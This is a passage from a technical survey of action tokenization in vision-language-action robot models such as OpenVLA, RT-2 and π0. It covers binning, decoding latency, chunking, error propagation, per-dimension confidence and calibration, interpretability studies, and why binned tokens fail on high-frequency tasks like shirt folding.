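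The developers then repeated the test with blocking control, so that the model's speed no longer affected how the robot moved. The 8-bit version succeeded 74.4% of the time and the 16-bit version 70.0%, a difference within the margin of error. The original drop of 13 points is a little under two standard errors, so its exact size is uncertain. But the drop disappeared under blocking control, which fits the developers' explanation that the tokens were as good as before and the delay changed how the robot moved in response to them.

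The same developers saw a subtler effect with RT-2-X, a version of RT-2 trained on data from many robots. It often output all-zero commands and froze, because the BridgeData demonstrations it had learned from begin with a command of zeros. Always taking the model's second-most-likely command helped, but taking it only when the most likely one was all zeros did worse, even though this seems the more sensible rule. The developers hypothesize that the extra query made the robot pause briefly in mid-movement, but they didn't test this separately.

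Delay also affects which image an investigator should look at. Brohan and colleagues ran RT-2 on a cloud service that the robot queried over a network, so the arm had time to move between the camera taking a picture and the robot receiving the command based on it. The investigator needs the image from the start of the prediction, because the image from the moment of the movement shows a later scene than the one the model received.

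When a policy predicts actions in chunks, some tokens never reach the robot. Liu and colleagues' policies predict 32 timesteps and execute the first 16 before predicting again. With a seven-dimensional command, binning produces 224 tokens per chunk in timestep-major order, so the last 112 go unused. A log of the model's output therefore contains twice as many commands as the robot executed.

Other systems predict a new chunk before the old one runs out and average the overlapping commands. *OpenVLA* mentions temporal smoothing as a possible way to get more precise movements, and AlphaNeural's *CogACT Base*, a copy of the model card for another VLA, describes an optional step that merges predicted actions. Suppose one chunk sets the displacement along x at one timestep to 1.4 centimetres, and a later chunk sets it to 0.6. If the two are weighted equally, the robot receives 1.0 centimetres,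 which neither token represents.

If the averaging weights are fixed, each token can still be traced, because it contributes a known share to one commanded number. Tracing is harder if the weights depend on how well the predictions agree, since changing one token then also changes how much the others count. Averaging can also bring back the problem with regression. If one chunk passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, their average can steer the robot into the obstacle.

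### One altered command and the path after it

Binning has locality, but the robot's path doesn't when each displacement starts where the last one ended. The position after timestep $t$ is then the starting position plus all the displacements so far:

$$p_t = p_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} d_i$$

Adding an error $\delta$ to displacement $d_k$ doesn't change the other displacements, but it shifts $p_k$ and every later position by $\delta$. Suppose five commands each move the gripper 1 centimetre along x. If the third moves it 1.4 centimetres instead, the gripper reaches 1, 2, 3.4, 4.4 and 5.4 centimetres rather than 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

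A changed rotation can do more damage if the controller measures displacements along the gripper's own axes, because turning the gripper also turns the direction of every later displacement. An error of three degrees puts the gripper about half a centimetre off course after ten centimetres of travel, and the gap grows with further travel. If the axes are fixed to the robot's base, the same error tilts the gripper but doesn't change its path.

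The shift lasts until the model detects and corrects it. OpenVLA receives a new image for every command, so it can respond at the next one, but it has only that image, with no record of its earlier commands and no joint readings. Its images are 224 pixels wide, so if the camera's view covers a metre of table, one pixel covers about 4.5 millimetres. The 4-millimetre error in the example would be smaller than a pixel, and the model might not correct it until the gripper closed in the wrong place.

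If a policy executes 16 timesteps between observations at 5 Hz, an error in the first command would affect the path for more than three seconds before the policy could correct it. The correction then changes the tokens the model produces, so a comparison of two full runs will show many different tokens after the altered one. To isolate the effect of one token, an investigator has to replay the rest of the recorded commands unchanged, preferably in a simulator.

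Absolute targets limit how far an error in one token spreads. If one token sends a joint 0.01 radians too far, the target for the next timestep is still correct, and the joint moves back towards it. This works as long as the arm touches nothing on the way. If the extra movement tips over a cup, returning the joint to its path doesn't set the cup upright.

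## What per-dimension tokens reveal about the model's decision

Token 31808 in first position means that OpenVLA commanded the BridgeData arm to move 1.41 centimetres along x, but it doesn't show why. The model may have located the spoon named in the instruction, reacted to a reflection on the table, or repeated a movement that most demonstrations contain at that point. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about the computation that produced the token. Binning makes some of that evidence easy to get, because the model computes a probability for every alternative value of each dimension.

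### Confidence in each dimension

At each of the seven positions, OpenVLA computes a score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the chosen token. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, compute it for each action dimension $d$ from the probabilities of its 256 bins:

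$$H_d = -\sum_{k=1}^{256} p_{d,k} \log p_{d,k}$$

It is zero if one bin has all the probability, and about 5.5 if all bins are equally likely.

Separate probabilities for each dimension matter because an average can hide uncertainty in one of them. If six tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the gripper token has 0.51, the average is 0.89, which suggests high confidence even though the choice between holding and releasing the cup was nearly even.

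A probability is useful as a warning only if it matches how often the robot succeeds. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, with 500 trials per task suite. They averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the robot's first movement and compared the result with whether the robot completed the task. Their main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of trials with similar confidence.

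They then repeated the comparison for single dimensions, using OpenVLA and MolmoAct, another VLA that bins each dimension. The error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions, and no dimension was consistently the best or worst. A correction fitted separately to each dimension beat a single correction for the average in every setting, sometimes reducing the error by almost 20%. They couldn't calculate per-dimension confidence for NORA, a VLA whose compressed tokens mix the dimensions.

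These figures compare a token's probability with the success of the whole task, which the model wasn't trained to predict. A high calibration error for displacement along x therefore doesn't show that the x commands were wrong. Calibration improved until about halfway through a trial and then levelled off or got worse, because a model can be confident about its next movement even after knocking over the bottle it was supposed to lift. When Zollo and Zemel averaged OpenVLA's confidence over 20 paraphrases of an instruction, calibration error fell by up to about 40%, so part of the original error reflected the wording of the instruction rather than the difficulty of the task.

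### Which uncertain tokens predict failure

Tang and colleagues tried to predict from OpenVLA's entropies whether a LIBERO run would fail. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one (0.5 for random guessing).

| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy of all tokens | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
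| Highest average over a window of timesteps | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Same, weighted by changes of direction | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| Same, with a learned weight per dimension | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

On LIBERO-10, which has the longest tasks, mean entropy predicted failure no better than guessing. Failed runs often had low entropy except for a short period around the mistake, and averaging over the whole run hid that rise. A run's highest entropy was an even worse predictor than the mean because successful runs also have brief peaks, so one uncertain token in a log is weak evidence of failure.

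The learned weights depend on having one token per dimension. The gripper received the highest permitted weight, 10, in all four suites. Vertical displacement received 10 in two suites, and pitch, the up-and-down tilt of the gripper, received 10 in the other two. Many of the remaining dimensions received the minimum of 1. This pattern is plausible, since robots often fail while grasping or lifting, but the weights aren't a precise measure of each dimension's risk. Tang and colleagues tuned them together with the window length and the weighting for changes of direction, and the extra tuning lowered the score on the Goal suite. Weights tuned on the Spatial suite scored 0.819 on Goal, slightly better than the weights tuned on Goal itself.

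### Why entropy can mislead

Like the training loss, entropy does not depend on how close two bins are. With a displacement range of 7 centimetres, a bin is 0.27 millimetres wide. If the model spreads its probability evenly over ten neighbouring bins, the entropy is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ and the confidence is only 0.1, but all ten commands lie within 3 millimetres of one another. If it splits its probability evenly between 2 centimetres left and 2 centimetres right, the entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ and the confidence is 0.5. Both measures therefore rate the first case as more uncertain, although its spread is harmless because the commands are nearly the same.

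An engineer can correct for this, because the detokenizer gives the value $\hat{a}_k$ of every bin. The standard deviation of the command follows directly from the probabilities:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sum_k p_k (\hat{a}_k - \mu)^2}, \qquad \mu = \sum_k p_k \hat{a}_k$$

The spread is about 0.8 millimetres for the ten neighbouring bins and 20 millimetres for the split. But a large spread isn't necessarily a bad sign either, because left and right may both be good ways around a bottle. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) makes this objection to variance and instead measures entropy over distinct groups of similar actions. An engineer could do something similar with binned tokens by summing the probabilities of neighbouring bins before calculating the entropy.

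### Attributing one token to the image and the words

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. One of them, integrated gradients, compares the real input with a baseline, such as a blurred image, and adds up the output's sensitivity to each part along the path between the two. For the chosen token $k$ of dimension $d$, with logit $z_k^{(d)}$, the contribution of input token $i$ (an image patch or a piece of a word) is

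$$S_i^{(d)} = (e_i - \tilde{e}_i)^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k^{(d)}\big(\tilde{e} + \alpha(e - \tilde{e})\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $e$ is the list of vectors that represent the real input and $\tilde{e}$ the corresponding list for the baseline. The contributions add up to the difference between the two logits.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a logit can rise without affecting the decision. Attributing a difference, such as the logit for "gripper closed" minus the logit for "gripper open", is therefore more informative than attributing a single logit. The result is a map of what favoured closing over opening at one timestep.

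Many applications compute a single attribution map for the whole output. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) applies integrated gradients to the average log-probability of all output tokens. Because the method is linear, the resulting map is the average of the maps for the individual tokens. If a patch showing the cup contributes 0.7 to the gripper token and nothing to the other six, its average contribution is 0.1. If it also contributes −0.7 to the token for vertical displacement, the average is 0.

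Separate maps can still be hard to interpret. Makowski and colleagues studied robots that navigate by moving forward, turning or stopping, and marked by hand the image regions that mattered at 200 decision points. Of the 1% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, between 42% and 52% fell inside the marked regions, depending on the model. Blurring parts of the image and measuring how the path changed did better, at 48% to 66%. With a third method, maps for words such as "stairs" highlighted the object, but maps for "move forward" were diffuse. A displacement bin doesn't name anything visible either, so its map may be just as hard to read. But the hand-drawn regions are an imperfect standard, because a model may be using something that a person would ignore.

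### Causes that pass through earlier tokens

Under autoregressive decoding, a token's probability can be higher than it would be given the image alone. In the earlier example, the robot can pass an obstacle by moving and turning left or by moving and turning right. Suppose OpenVLA assigns the two options equal probability. Once it has decoded a token for moving left, the token for turning left may have a probability of 0.99. Given only the image, the probability of a left turn was about 0.5, which is what RT-1 would output.

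The same dependence complicates attribution. Suppose an investigator covers the cup in the image, and the gripper token changes from "closed" to "open". The cup may have influenced the gripper token directly, or it may have changed the six displacement tokens that come first, which then changed the gripper token. To separate the two, the investigator can cover the cup again but force the displacement tokens to keep their original values. If the gripper token is still "closed", the cup's influence passed through the displacement tokens. Integrated gradients, as Makowski and colleagues apply it, holds the generated tokens fixed, so it measures only direct influence and would miss the cup's influence in this case.

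A decision such as "pick up the bowl next to the ramekin" also has no token of its own. It is spread over the displacement, rotation and gripper tokens of dozens of timesteps. Each scene in LIBERO's Spatial suite has two black bowls, and a model moving the robot toward the wrong one could assign a probability of 0.95 to every token on the way. A reader could translate each token into a motion, but the error would be in the choice of bowl, which the model made somewhere in its hidden layers.

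### Looking inside OpenVLA

Several groups have looked for such choices directly. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded 50 successful runs on the Spatial suite. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on each of OpenVLA's 33 hidden layers to detect facts such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the robot should move towards the plate". Accuracy exceeded 90% in most layers. They had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such order.

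The accuracy figures can be misleading because Lu and colleagues removed facts that were true less than 1% or more than 99% of the time but didn't otherwise balance the data. For a fact that is true 5% of the time, a probe that always outputs "no" is 95% accurate. Probes also can't show that the model uses the information they detect. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) found that activations also predict how the scene will change between timesteps, but this too is evidence of what the model encodes, not what it acts on.

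Interventions can provide that evidence. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* changes individual neurons in OpenVLA while it controls a simulated robot. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, and the researchers interpret the vector by finding the vocabulary tokens it makes more likely. They held 10 or 20 neurons associated with words such as "fast" at a constant value, and did the same for "slow". Over ten tasks with ten runs each, the "fast" neurons produced movements that were 28% larger on average, though the effect ranged from slightly negative to very large across settings.

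This is causal evidence that concepts from language training still influence OpenVLA's movements, and inspecting action tokens could not have provided it. The tokens did help the analysis, because they share a vocabulary with words and so the researchers could see which neurons promote them. They found such neurons in every layer, with most in the last, so the model has no clean boundary between processing the task and computing the command. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends the method by training a controller to adjust the neurons during the task.

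In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked connections instead of changing neurons. During decoding, they stopped the action tokens from drawing directly on either the text or the images. They did this in OpenVLA and in π0.5, a VLA with continuous outputs. The table gives the range of success rates over four LIBERO suites.

| Blocked during decoding | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58–76% | 94–100% |
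| Text | 0% | 39–99% |
| Images | 1–44% | 0–4% |

Blocking the text positions in OpenVLA removes both the instruction and the fixed wording around it. It can also remove information about the image, which these positions can carry because the text comes after the image. The effect of blocking them therefore doesn't show that OpenVLA follows its instructions more closely. When Shi and colleagues replaced the target object in an instruction with another, the robots often didn't change their behaviour accordingly.

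Binning may make it harder to replace a model's activations with approximations without disrupting its behavior. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of learned features and then rebuild it. The rebuilt activations captured 87% to 96% of the variance in OpenVLA's originals, but when the researchers substituted them in any layer except the last, the model failed every task. With OpenVLA-OFT, a version that outputs continuous values, the robot succeeded 99.2% of the time.

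Grant and colleagues attribute the failures to small errors that push a choice into the wrong bin and then compound over the seven tokens. A shift of one bin is only 1/255 of the range, too small to ruin a task by itself, so the errors must have grown much larger along the way. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of binning, because OpenVLA-OFT also predicts eight timesteps in parallel (*AWARE*, 2026), so errors can't pass from one token to the next. Grant and colleagues cite another study that lowered OpenVLA's success rate by suppressing features of this kind, so sparse autoencoders can evidently work in a binned model.

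### Attribution without action tokens

Attribution and intervention need a number to explain, and it doesn't have to be a token's logit. Activation patching, for example, runs a model on a clean input and a corrupted one, then repeats the corrupted run with the activation $a_\ell$ of one layer copied from the clean run. The layer's effect is the resulting change in some measure $M$:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}) - M(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}})$$

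In a binned model, $M$ could be the logit of the gripper token. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* applies the method to π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, which both use flow matching to turn random noise into a chunk of continuous commands over several steps. For these models, $M$ is the error in the model's output at a given step. The researchers took 10,000 timesteps from LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions such as "left" for "right", but comparatively little to more abstract wording or to the name of an object that wasn't there.

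The study also tested attribution patching, a faster, gradient-based approximation of activation patching. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T but not for π0.5. Gradient-based maps of a binned model's tokens could be wrong in the same way, so they need checking against real interventions.

Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, attribute the output of Evo-1, another flow-matching model, to image patches, words and the robot's joint readings. They explain the sum of the squared outputs over all steps from noise to command:

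$$\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert f_\theta(Z_t, C, t) \rVert^2$$

Here $Z_t$ is the partly refined chunk and $C$ represents the input. Removing the image regions that the method ranked highest disrupted the robot more than removing random regions of the same size. But $\phi$ combines all dimensions and timesteps, and squaring removes the difference between left and right, so the map can't explain why the gripper opened. That limitation comes from the choice of $\phi$, and a researcher could instead attribute the gripper value at the third timestep, which is also a number with a gradient.

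Some of the most direct evidence about why a VLA moves in a particular way comes from models without binned tokens. Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of one such model, π0.5, during one task and inserted them while the robot was in a different scene with a different instruction. Excluding near ties, the robot's movements matched the recorded task rather than the new one 99.6% of the time. In a later test on a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, so the inserted activations specified a place rather than an object.

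Continuous models don't provide a ready-made probability for each value. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, includes methods that sample several actions for the same observation and measure how much they differ, which takes extra computation at every decision. These methods don't work for OpenVLA-OFT, which computes a single command by regression and always returns the same one for the same observation.

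## Sequence length and decoding time

With binning, the model predicts each commanded number separately, so each number has its own probability. On a fast robot with many joints, a large model can take longer to make these predictions than the robot takes to carry out the movement.

### Counting the tokens

For a chunk that lasts $c$ seconds, on a robot with control frequency $f$ and $D$ action dimensions, the number of tokens is

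$$n = f \times c \times D$$

Pertsch and colleagues report token counts for one-second chunks from four robot datasets. In one of these, table bussing, a single arm clears a table by sorting dishes and rubbish.

| Data | Action dimensions | Control frequency | Tokens per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 7 | 5 Hz | 35 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 Hz | 105 |
| Table bussing | 7 | 20 Hz | 140 |
| Shirt folding with two arms | 14 | 50 Hz | 700 |

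Nothing else affects the token count. Using 1,024 intervals instead of 256 makes each command four times as precise without adding a token. But an arm that holds still for a second takes as many tokens as one that spends that second folding a sleeve.

Many developers fix the number of timesteps in a chunk rather than its duration. Liu and colleagues use 32 timesteps on most of their benchmarks. On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with twelve action dimensions at 20 Hz, binning turns each chunk into 384 tokens, which cover 1.6 seconds of movement. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with four dimensions at 80 Hz, each chunk becomes 128 tokens and covers 0.4 seconds, or 320 tokens per second. This is more than twice the rate for table bussing, although each command has only four numbers. If the robot executes only half of each chunk before the model predicts again, every second of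 movement takes twice as many tokens.

### Why each extra token takes so long

A VLA first processes all the image and instruction tokens in a single pass, called prefill. In OpenVLA, this pass covers 291 tokens, 256 of them from the camera image, and produces the first action token. It also caches intermediate results so that later passes don't have to process the image again. Each further token needs its own pass, as *Efficient VLA Inference via Retrieval-Based Speculation and Hardware Acceleration* (2026) explains. RT-1 has no later passes because its action tokens don't depend on one another.

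The time for $n$ action tokens is therefore roughly

$$t(n) = t_{\text{first}} + (n - 1)\,t_{\text{token}}$$

where $t_{\text{first}}$ includes encoding the image. Waseem and Hassan (2026), in *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?*, measured both parts for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA. On an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, prefill took 9.2 milliseconds per 100 tokens, while every decoded token took 17 milliseconds. An output token therefore took about 180 times as long as an input token.

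The difference comes from memory. In each pass, the GPU has to fetch all of the model's weights, about 13.5 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Prefill uses each fetched weight for hundreds of tokens at once, but a decoding pass uses it for only one. The RTX 4090 reads about 955 gigabytes per second, so fetching the weights takes 14 of the 17 milliseconds. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to mount on a robot, reads only 253 gigabytes per second and needs 59 milliseconds per token.

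Faster memory helps less than these figures suggest. An H100, a data-centre GPU, could fetch the weights in 3.7 milliseconds, but Waseem and Hassan measured 9.6 milliseconds per token. Each pass consists of more than a thousand operations, many of them so short that they leave much of the memory bandwidth unused. Compiling the model, which merges some of these operations, reduced the time to 5.7 milliseconds.

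The time per token rises only slightly as the sequence gets longer. Each token adds about half a megabyte to Llama 2's cache, so 700 tokens add less than 3% to the data the GPU reads in each pass. Total decoding time therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of tokens.

On the RTX 4090, OpenVLA took 142 milliseconds per command with CUDA graphs, which let the GPU replay a recorded series of operations without waiting for the CPU to launch each one. Six decoding passes account for about 102 milliseconds of this, and processing the image and running the first pass account for the other 40. Removing three quarters of the image tokens saved only 16 milliseconds. With 700 action tokens, image processing and the first pass would account for less than 1% of the total time.

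### From 7 tokens to 700

Measured speeds for single commands vary widely with the model and the hardware. *OpenVLA* reports about 6 Hz on an RTX 4090 without compilation or other ways to speed up decoding. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) timed the same model on an A100, an older data-centre GPU, and adapted it to the two-armed ALOHA robot, with fourteen action dimensions and three camera images. Waseem and Hassan's figures in this table are for ordinary PyTorch without CUDA graphs.

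| Model | Hardware | Tokens per command | Commands per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, 55 billion parameters | cloud TPUs | 8 | 1–3 | Brohan and colleagues |
| RT-2, 5 billion parameters | cloud TPUs | 8 | about 5 | Brohan and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | RTX 4090 | 7 | about 6 | *OpenVLA* |
| OpenVLA | A100 | 7 | 4.2 | Kim and colleagues |
| OpenVLA on ALOHA | A100 | 14 | 1.8 | Kim and colleagues |
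| OpenVLA | H100 | 7 | 9.6 | Waseem and Hassan |
| OpenVLA | RTX 4090 | 7 | 4.7 | Waseem and Hassan |
| OpenVLA | Jetson Thor | 7 | 2.2 | Waseem and Hassan |

These speeds are fast enough for BridgeData's 5 Hz arm on some of the hardware, but far below the shirt-folding robot's 50 Hz. Kim and colleagues ran ALOHA at 25 Hz and left the autoregressive version of OpenVLA out of their robot trials because it was too slow.

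At 6 Hz, seven tokens take 167 milliseconds. Part of that time goes to processing the image, so each token takes at most 24 milliseconds. By this rough estimate, the 700 tokens for one second of shirt folding would take up to 17 seconds to generate.

Later measurements support an estimate of this size. At 17 milliseconds per token, the RTX 4090 would need about 12 seconds to generate 700 tokens. Waseem and Hassan also timed LLaVA-VLA, an autoregressive model of similar size that outputs 37 tokens for a chunk of five commands. In ordinary PyTorch on the same card, a chunk took 998 milliseconds, or 27 milliseconds per token including the time to process the image. At that rate, 700 tokens would take 19 seconds.

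To move without pausing, a robot needs $fD$ tokens per second of movement, so each token must take less than $1/(fD)$ seconds. The next table compares this limit with estimated decoding times for one second of movement. Each estimate is the token count multiplied by the per-token time measured with CUDA graphs, excluding the first pass.

| Data | Limit per token | H100 (9.6 ms) | RTX 4090 (17 ms) | Jetson Thor (59 ms) |
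|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 28.6 ms | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | 2.1 s |
| DROID | 9.5 ms | 1.0 s | 1.8 s | 6.2 s |
| Table bussing | 7.1 ms | 1.3 s | 2.4 s | 8.3 s |
| Shirt folding | 1.4 ms | 6.7 s | 12 s | 41 s |

With the compiled model, an H100 could just keep up with table bussing, at about 0.8 seconds of decoding per second of movement. Shirt folding would still take 4 seconds for each second of movement.

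A smaller model on a newer chip could decode much faster. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* that a 2-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's B100 would generate 700 action tokens in 328 milliseconds. This is a theoretical limit that assumes every operation uses the chip's full memory bandwidth or computing power. When they tested their method on a carefully tuned VLA with continuous outputs, the real system reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. Decoding may fall further short, since the H100 reached only 39% of its memory-bandwidth limit before compilation. At 39%, the B100 would need 0.84 seconds, still less than the second of movement.

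Binning at 50 Hz is therefore possible, but it leaves little room for a larger model or cheaper hardware. It is also slower than the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a version with a diffusion action head takes 3.2 milliseconds to produce the same chunk, about 100 times faster than token-by-token decoding.

### When delay alone causes failure

A model can predict good tokens and still fail because they arrive too late. The 8-bit version of OpenVLA is the clearest example. It succeeded in 58.1% of trials, compared with 71.3% for the 16-bit version. Rounding the weights is unlikely to explain the drop, because a 4-bit version rounds them more coarsely and succeeded in 71.9% of trials.

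The 4-bit version ran at 3 Hz on the A5000 GPU used for the trials, while the 8-bit version ran at only 1.2 Hz because its extra operations took more time than it saved by loading smaller weights. The 4-bit version predicted recorded tokens about as accurately as the other two versions. It also succeeded about as often as they did, in 68.8% of trials, under blocking control, which removes the effect of model speed.

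The slowdown came from the software of the time, not from 8-bit weights themselves. Waseem and Hassan found that, with newer software, 8-bit weights made OpenVLA decode about 1.4 times as fast on an H100 and twice as fast on a Jetson Thor.

The demonstrations ran at 5 Hz. Slowing control to 3 Hz did not measurably reduce performance, but slowing it to 1.2 Hz did. The cut-off probably depends on the task. These trials used stationary objects, such as an eggplant to put in a pot, and a moving object such as a rolling can would leave less time to react.

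Blocking control removes the timing mismatch, but it makes the robot wait. If a model needs 17 seconds to decode each second of movement, a 20-second task takes six minutes. Waiting may do no harm if the scene stays still, and Pertsch and colleagues saw no loss on stationary tasks with a FAST model that took about 750 milliseconds per chunk. But a robot can't pause while swinging a shirt to flatten it, because the cloth keeps moving.

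### What chunking changes

Chunking reduces how often the model processes the images, but with binning it doesn't reduce the number of action tokens. Suppose OpenVLA controls a 5 Hz arm from an RTX 4090 with CUDA graphs. Five separate commands take 5 × 142.4 = 712 milliseconds. A version that predicted all five as one chunk would run the first pass once and then decode 34 more tokens, taking about 618 milliseconds, which is only 13% less.

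Kim and colleagues note more generally that a chunk of $K$ timesteps needs $KD$ passes instead of $D$, so the robot waits about $K$ times as long for each chunk. Models that produce a whole chunk at once don't have this problem. Jiang and colleagues calculate that lengthening a diffusion model's chunk from 50 timesteps to 250 adds only 11% to the total time, and parallel decoding gives binned tokens a similar advantage for short chunks.

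Longer chunks also make the robot act on older images. If decoding takes 0.6 seconds and the chunk lasts one second, the robot finishes the last command 1.6 seconds after the camera took the picture. Jiang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which executing more commands per prediction makes movement smoother but slows the robot's response to changes around it.

A robot can avoid pauses by requesting a new chunk while it executes the old one. Waseem and Hassan model a scheduler that does this when about half the commands remain. With LLaVA-VLA's five-command chunks at 20 Hz, the scheduler would make the request with two commands left, which allows 100 milliseconds for the next prediction. LLaVA-VLA took 484 milliseconds on an H100 in ordinary PyTorch, so the robot would stand still for about 380 milliseconds.

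Making the chunk longer doesn't solve this, because the time available and the number of tokens grow in proportion. If decoding starts when half of the current chunk remains, each token must take less than $1/(2fD)$ seconds, whatever the chunk's length. For seven dimensions at 20 Hz, the limit is 3.6 milliseconds, and even the compiled model on an H100 takes 5.7 milliseconds per token.

The robot could request the next chunk as soon as it starts the current one. This would double the limit to 7.1 milliseconds, which the H100 can meet. But with one-second chunks, the commands would then depend on an image between one and two seconds old. If someone moves a cup just after the camera takes that image, the robot will keep reaching for the old position for almost two seconds.

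## Learning from high-frequency data and the reported failures

A robot can sometimes wait for a slow model, but waiting doesn't help if the model has learned to output the wrong tokens. Pertsch and colleagues attribute binning's poor results on fast, dexterous tasks to this kind of learning problem. As timesteps get shorter, each token adds less new information, so a model can do well in training by copying earlier ones.

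### Why copying scores well

Suppose a recorded command follows a sine wave that spans the whole range from −1 to 1 and completes one cycle in a second. With $n$ samples per second, neighbouring samples differ by at most about $2\pi/n$. Each of the 256 bins is 2/256 wide, so the largest change per step, measured in bins, is

$$\frac{2\pi/n}{2/256} = \frac{256\pi}{n} \approx \frac{804}{n}$$

The table gives this figure and the average change for several sampling rates. The last column is the approximate loss per token of a model that ignores the images and spreads its probability evenly over every bin the value could reach from its previous bin.

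| Samples per second | Largest change | Average change | Loss without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 bins | 20 bins | 4.2 |
| 50 | 16 bins | 10 bins | 3.5 |
| 200 | 4 bins | 2.6 bins | 2.2 |
| 800 | 1 bin | 0.6 bins | 1.1 |

Guessing uniformly among all 256 bins gives a loss of 5.5. At 800 samples per second, a model can remove four fifths of that loss using only the previous token. Robots rarely receive 800 commands per second, but slow movement has the same effect as a high sampling rate. If the cycle takes 16 seconds, a robot running at 50 Hz also records 800 samples of it.

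During training, the model predicts each token from the recorded tokens before it, so a copied value is never more than one step out of date. Copying causes trouble when the model controls a robot, because the earlier tokens are then its own predictions. In the 800-sample wave, about 290 steps leave the bin unchanged, 255 move it up by one and 255 move it down by one. A model that hasn't learned to tell up from down will therefore rate "no change" as most likely. If decoding always picks the most likely token, the model repeats its first value for the whole chunk.

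When a chunk has several action dimensions, the value to copy is usually more than one token back. In timestep-major order, it is one full command earlier, which is 7 tokens for a single arm and 14 for two arms. This does little to prevent copying, because a language model can easily learn to look back a fixed distance. The first command in a chunk has no earlier command to copy, but Pertsch and colleagues also put the robot's current joint positions, rounded to 256 levels, in the prompt. If the commands are absolute joint targets, a model that copies those positions holds the robot still. If they are displacements or velocities, copying the previous command keeps the robot moving in the same direction at the same speed.

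Copying also makes token accuracy a less useful measure of progress than it was for OpenVLA. For a model that predicts chunks at 50 Hz, high accuracy may only reflect how little the arm moves between timesteps. Engineers can check this by counting how many tokens would be correct if the model simply repeated the previous command.

The argument can also be put in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information that an observation $o$ provides about a chunk is the sum of what it adds at each token:

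$$I(T_1, \dots, T_n;\, o) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(T_i;\, o \mid T_1, \dots, T_{i-1})$$

Sampling the same movement more often leaves the left side roughly unchanged but adds terms to the right. If the images and the instruction can lower the loss for a whole chunk by 20, the reduction per token is 0.57 for a chunk of 35 tokens and 0.03 for a chunk of 700.

Pertsch and colleagues argue that the learning signal is proportional to the new information in each token, so training slows down as that information shrinks. This is a claim about how training behaves in practice, and the formula doesn't prove it, because the total benefit of using the images is the same at both rates. A model quickly gets the large improvement from copying, and the remaining improvement may be spread too thinly for it to learn in a reasonable time.

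### The spline experiment

Pertsch and colleagues tested the argument on synthetic curves. They trained a small autoregressive model to take four random points and output the cubic spline (a smooth curve) that passes through them. They divided the curve's values into 256 bins and varied the number of samples per curve from 25 to 800, without changing the curves.

The binned model predicted the curves well at low sampling rates. Its error rose steeply as the rate increased, until it copied the first value and drew a flat line. A model trained on compressed tokens had a low error at every rate.

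This is the cleanest evidence against binning at high frequencies. The task has no robot, so a late command can't cause the failure, and the curves are equally complex at every rate. However, raising the sampling rate changes two things at once: each token carries less new information, and the model has to make up to 32 times as many predictions in a row, which gives errors more chances to build up. The comparison also assumes the same number of training steps at every rate, so it shows that binned models learn more slowly from densely sampled curves, but not whether longer training would fix the problem.

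### Table bussing and shirt folding

The robot experiments used π0, a VLA built on a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. Pertsch and colleagues trained versions of it with different action tokens, and each version predicted one second of movement at a time.

In table bussing, an arm controlled at 20 Hz sorts twelve objects, which are deliberately arranged to make the task difficult, with cutlery on top of rubbish and objects blocking one another. In shirt folding, two arms controlled at 50 Hz fold a shirt that starts flat on a table, and a person judges the result. The binned policies made no progress on either task. This is a particularly poor result for table bussing, because the score is the percentage of objects put in the right place, so sorting even one object would have earned credit.

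Policies using FAST tokens learned both tasks. Policies using tokens from a small neural network trained to compress action chunks also learned them, but were sometimes less successful. The advantage over binning therefore doesn't depend on FAST's particular compression method.

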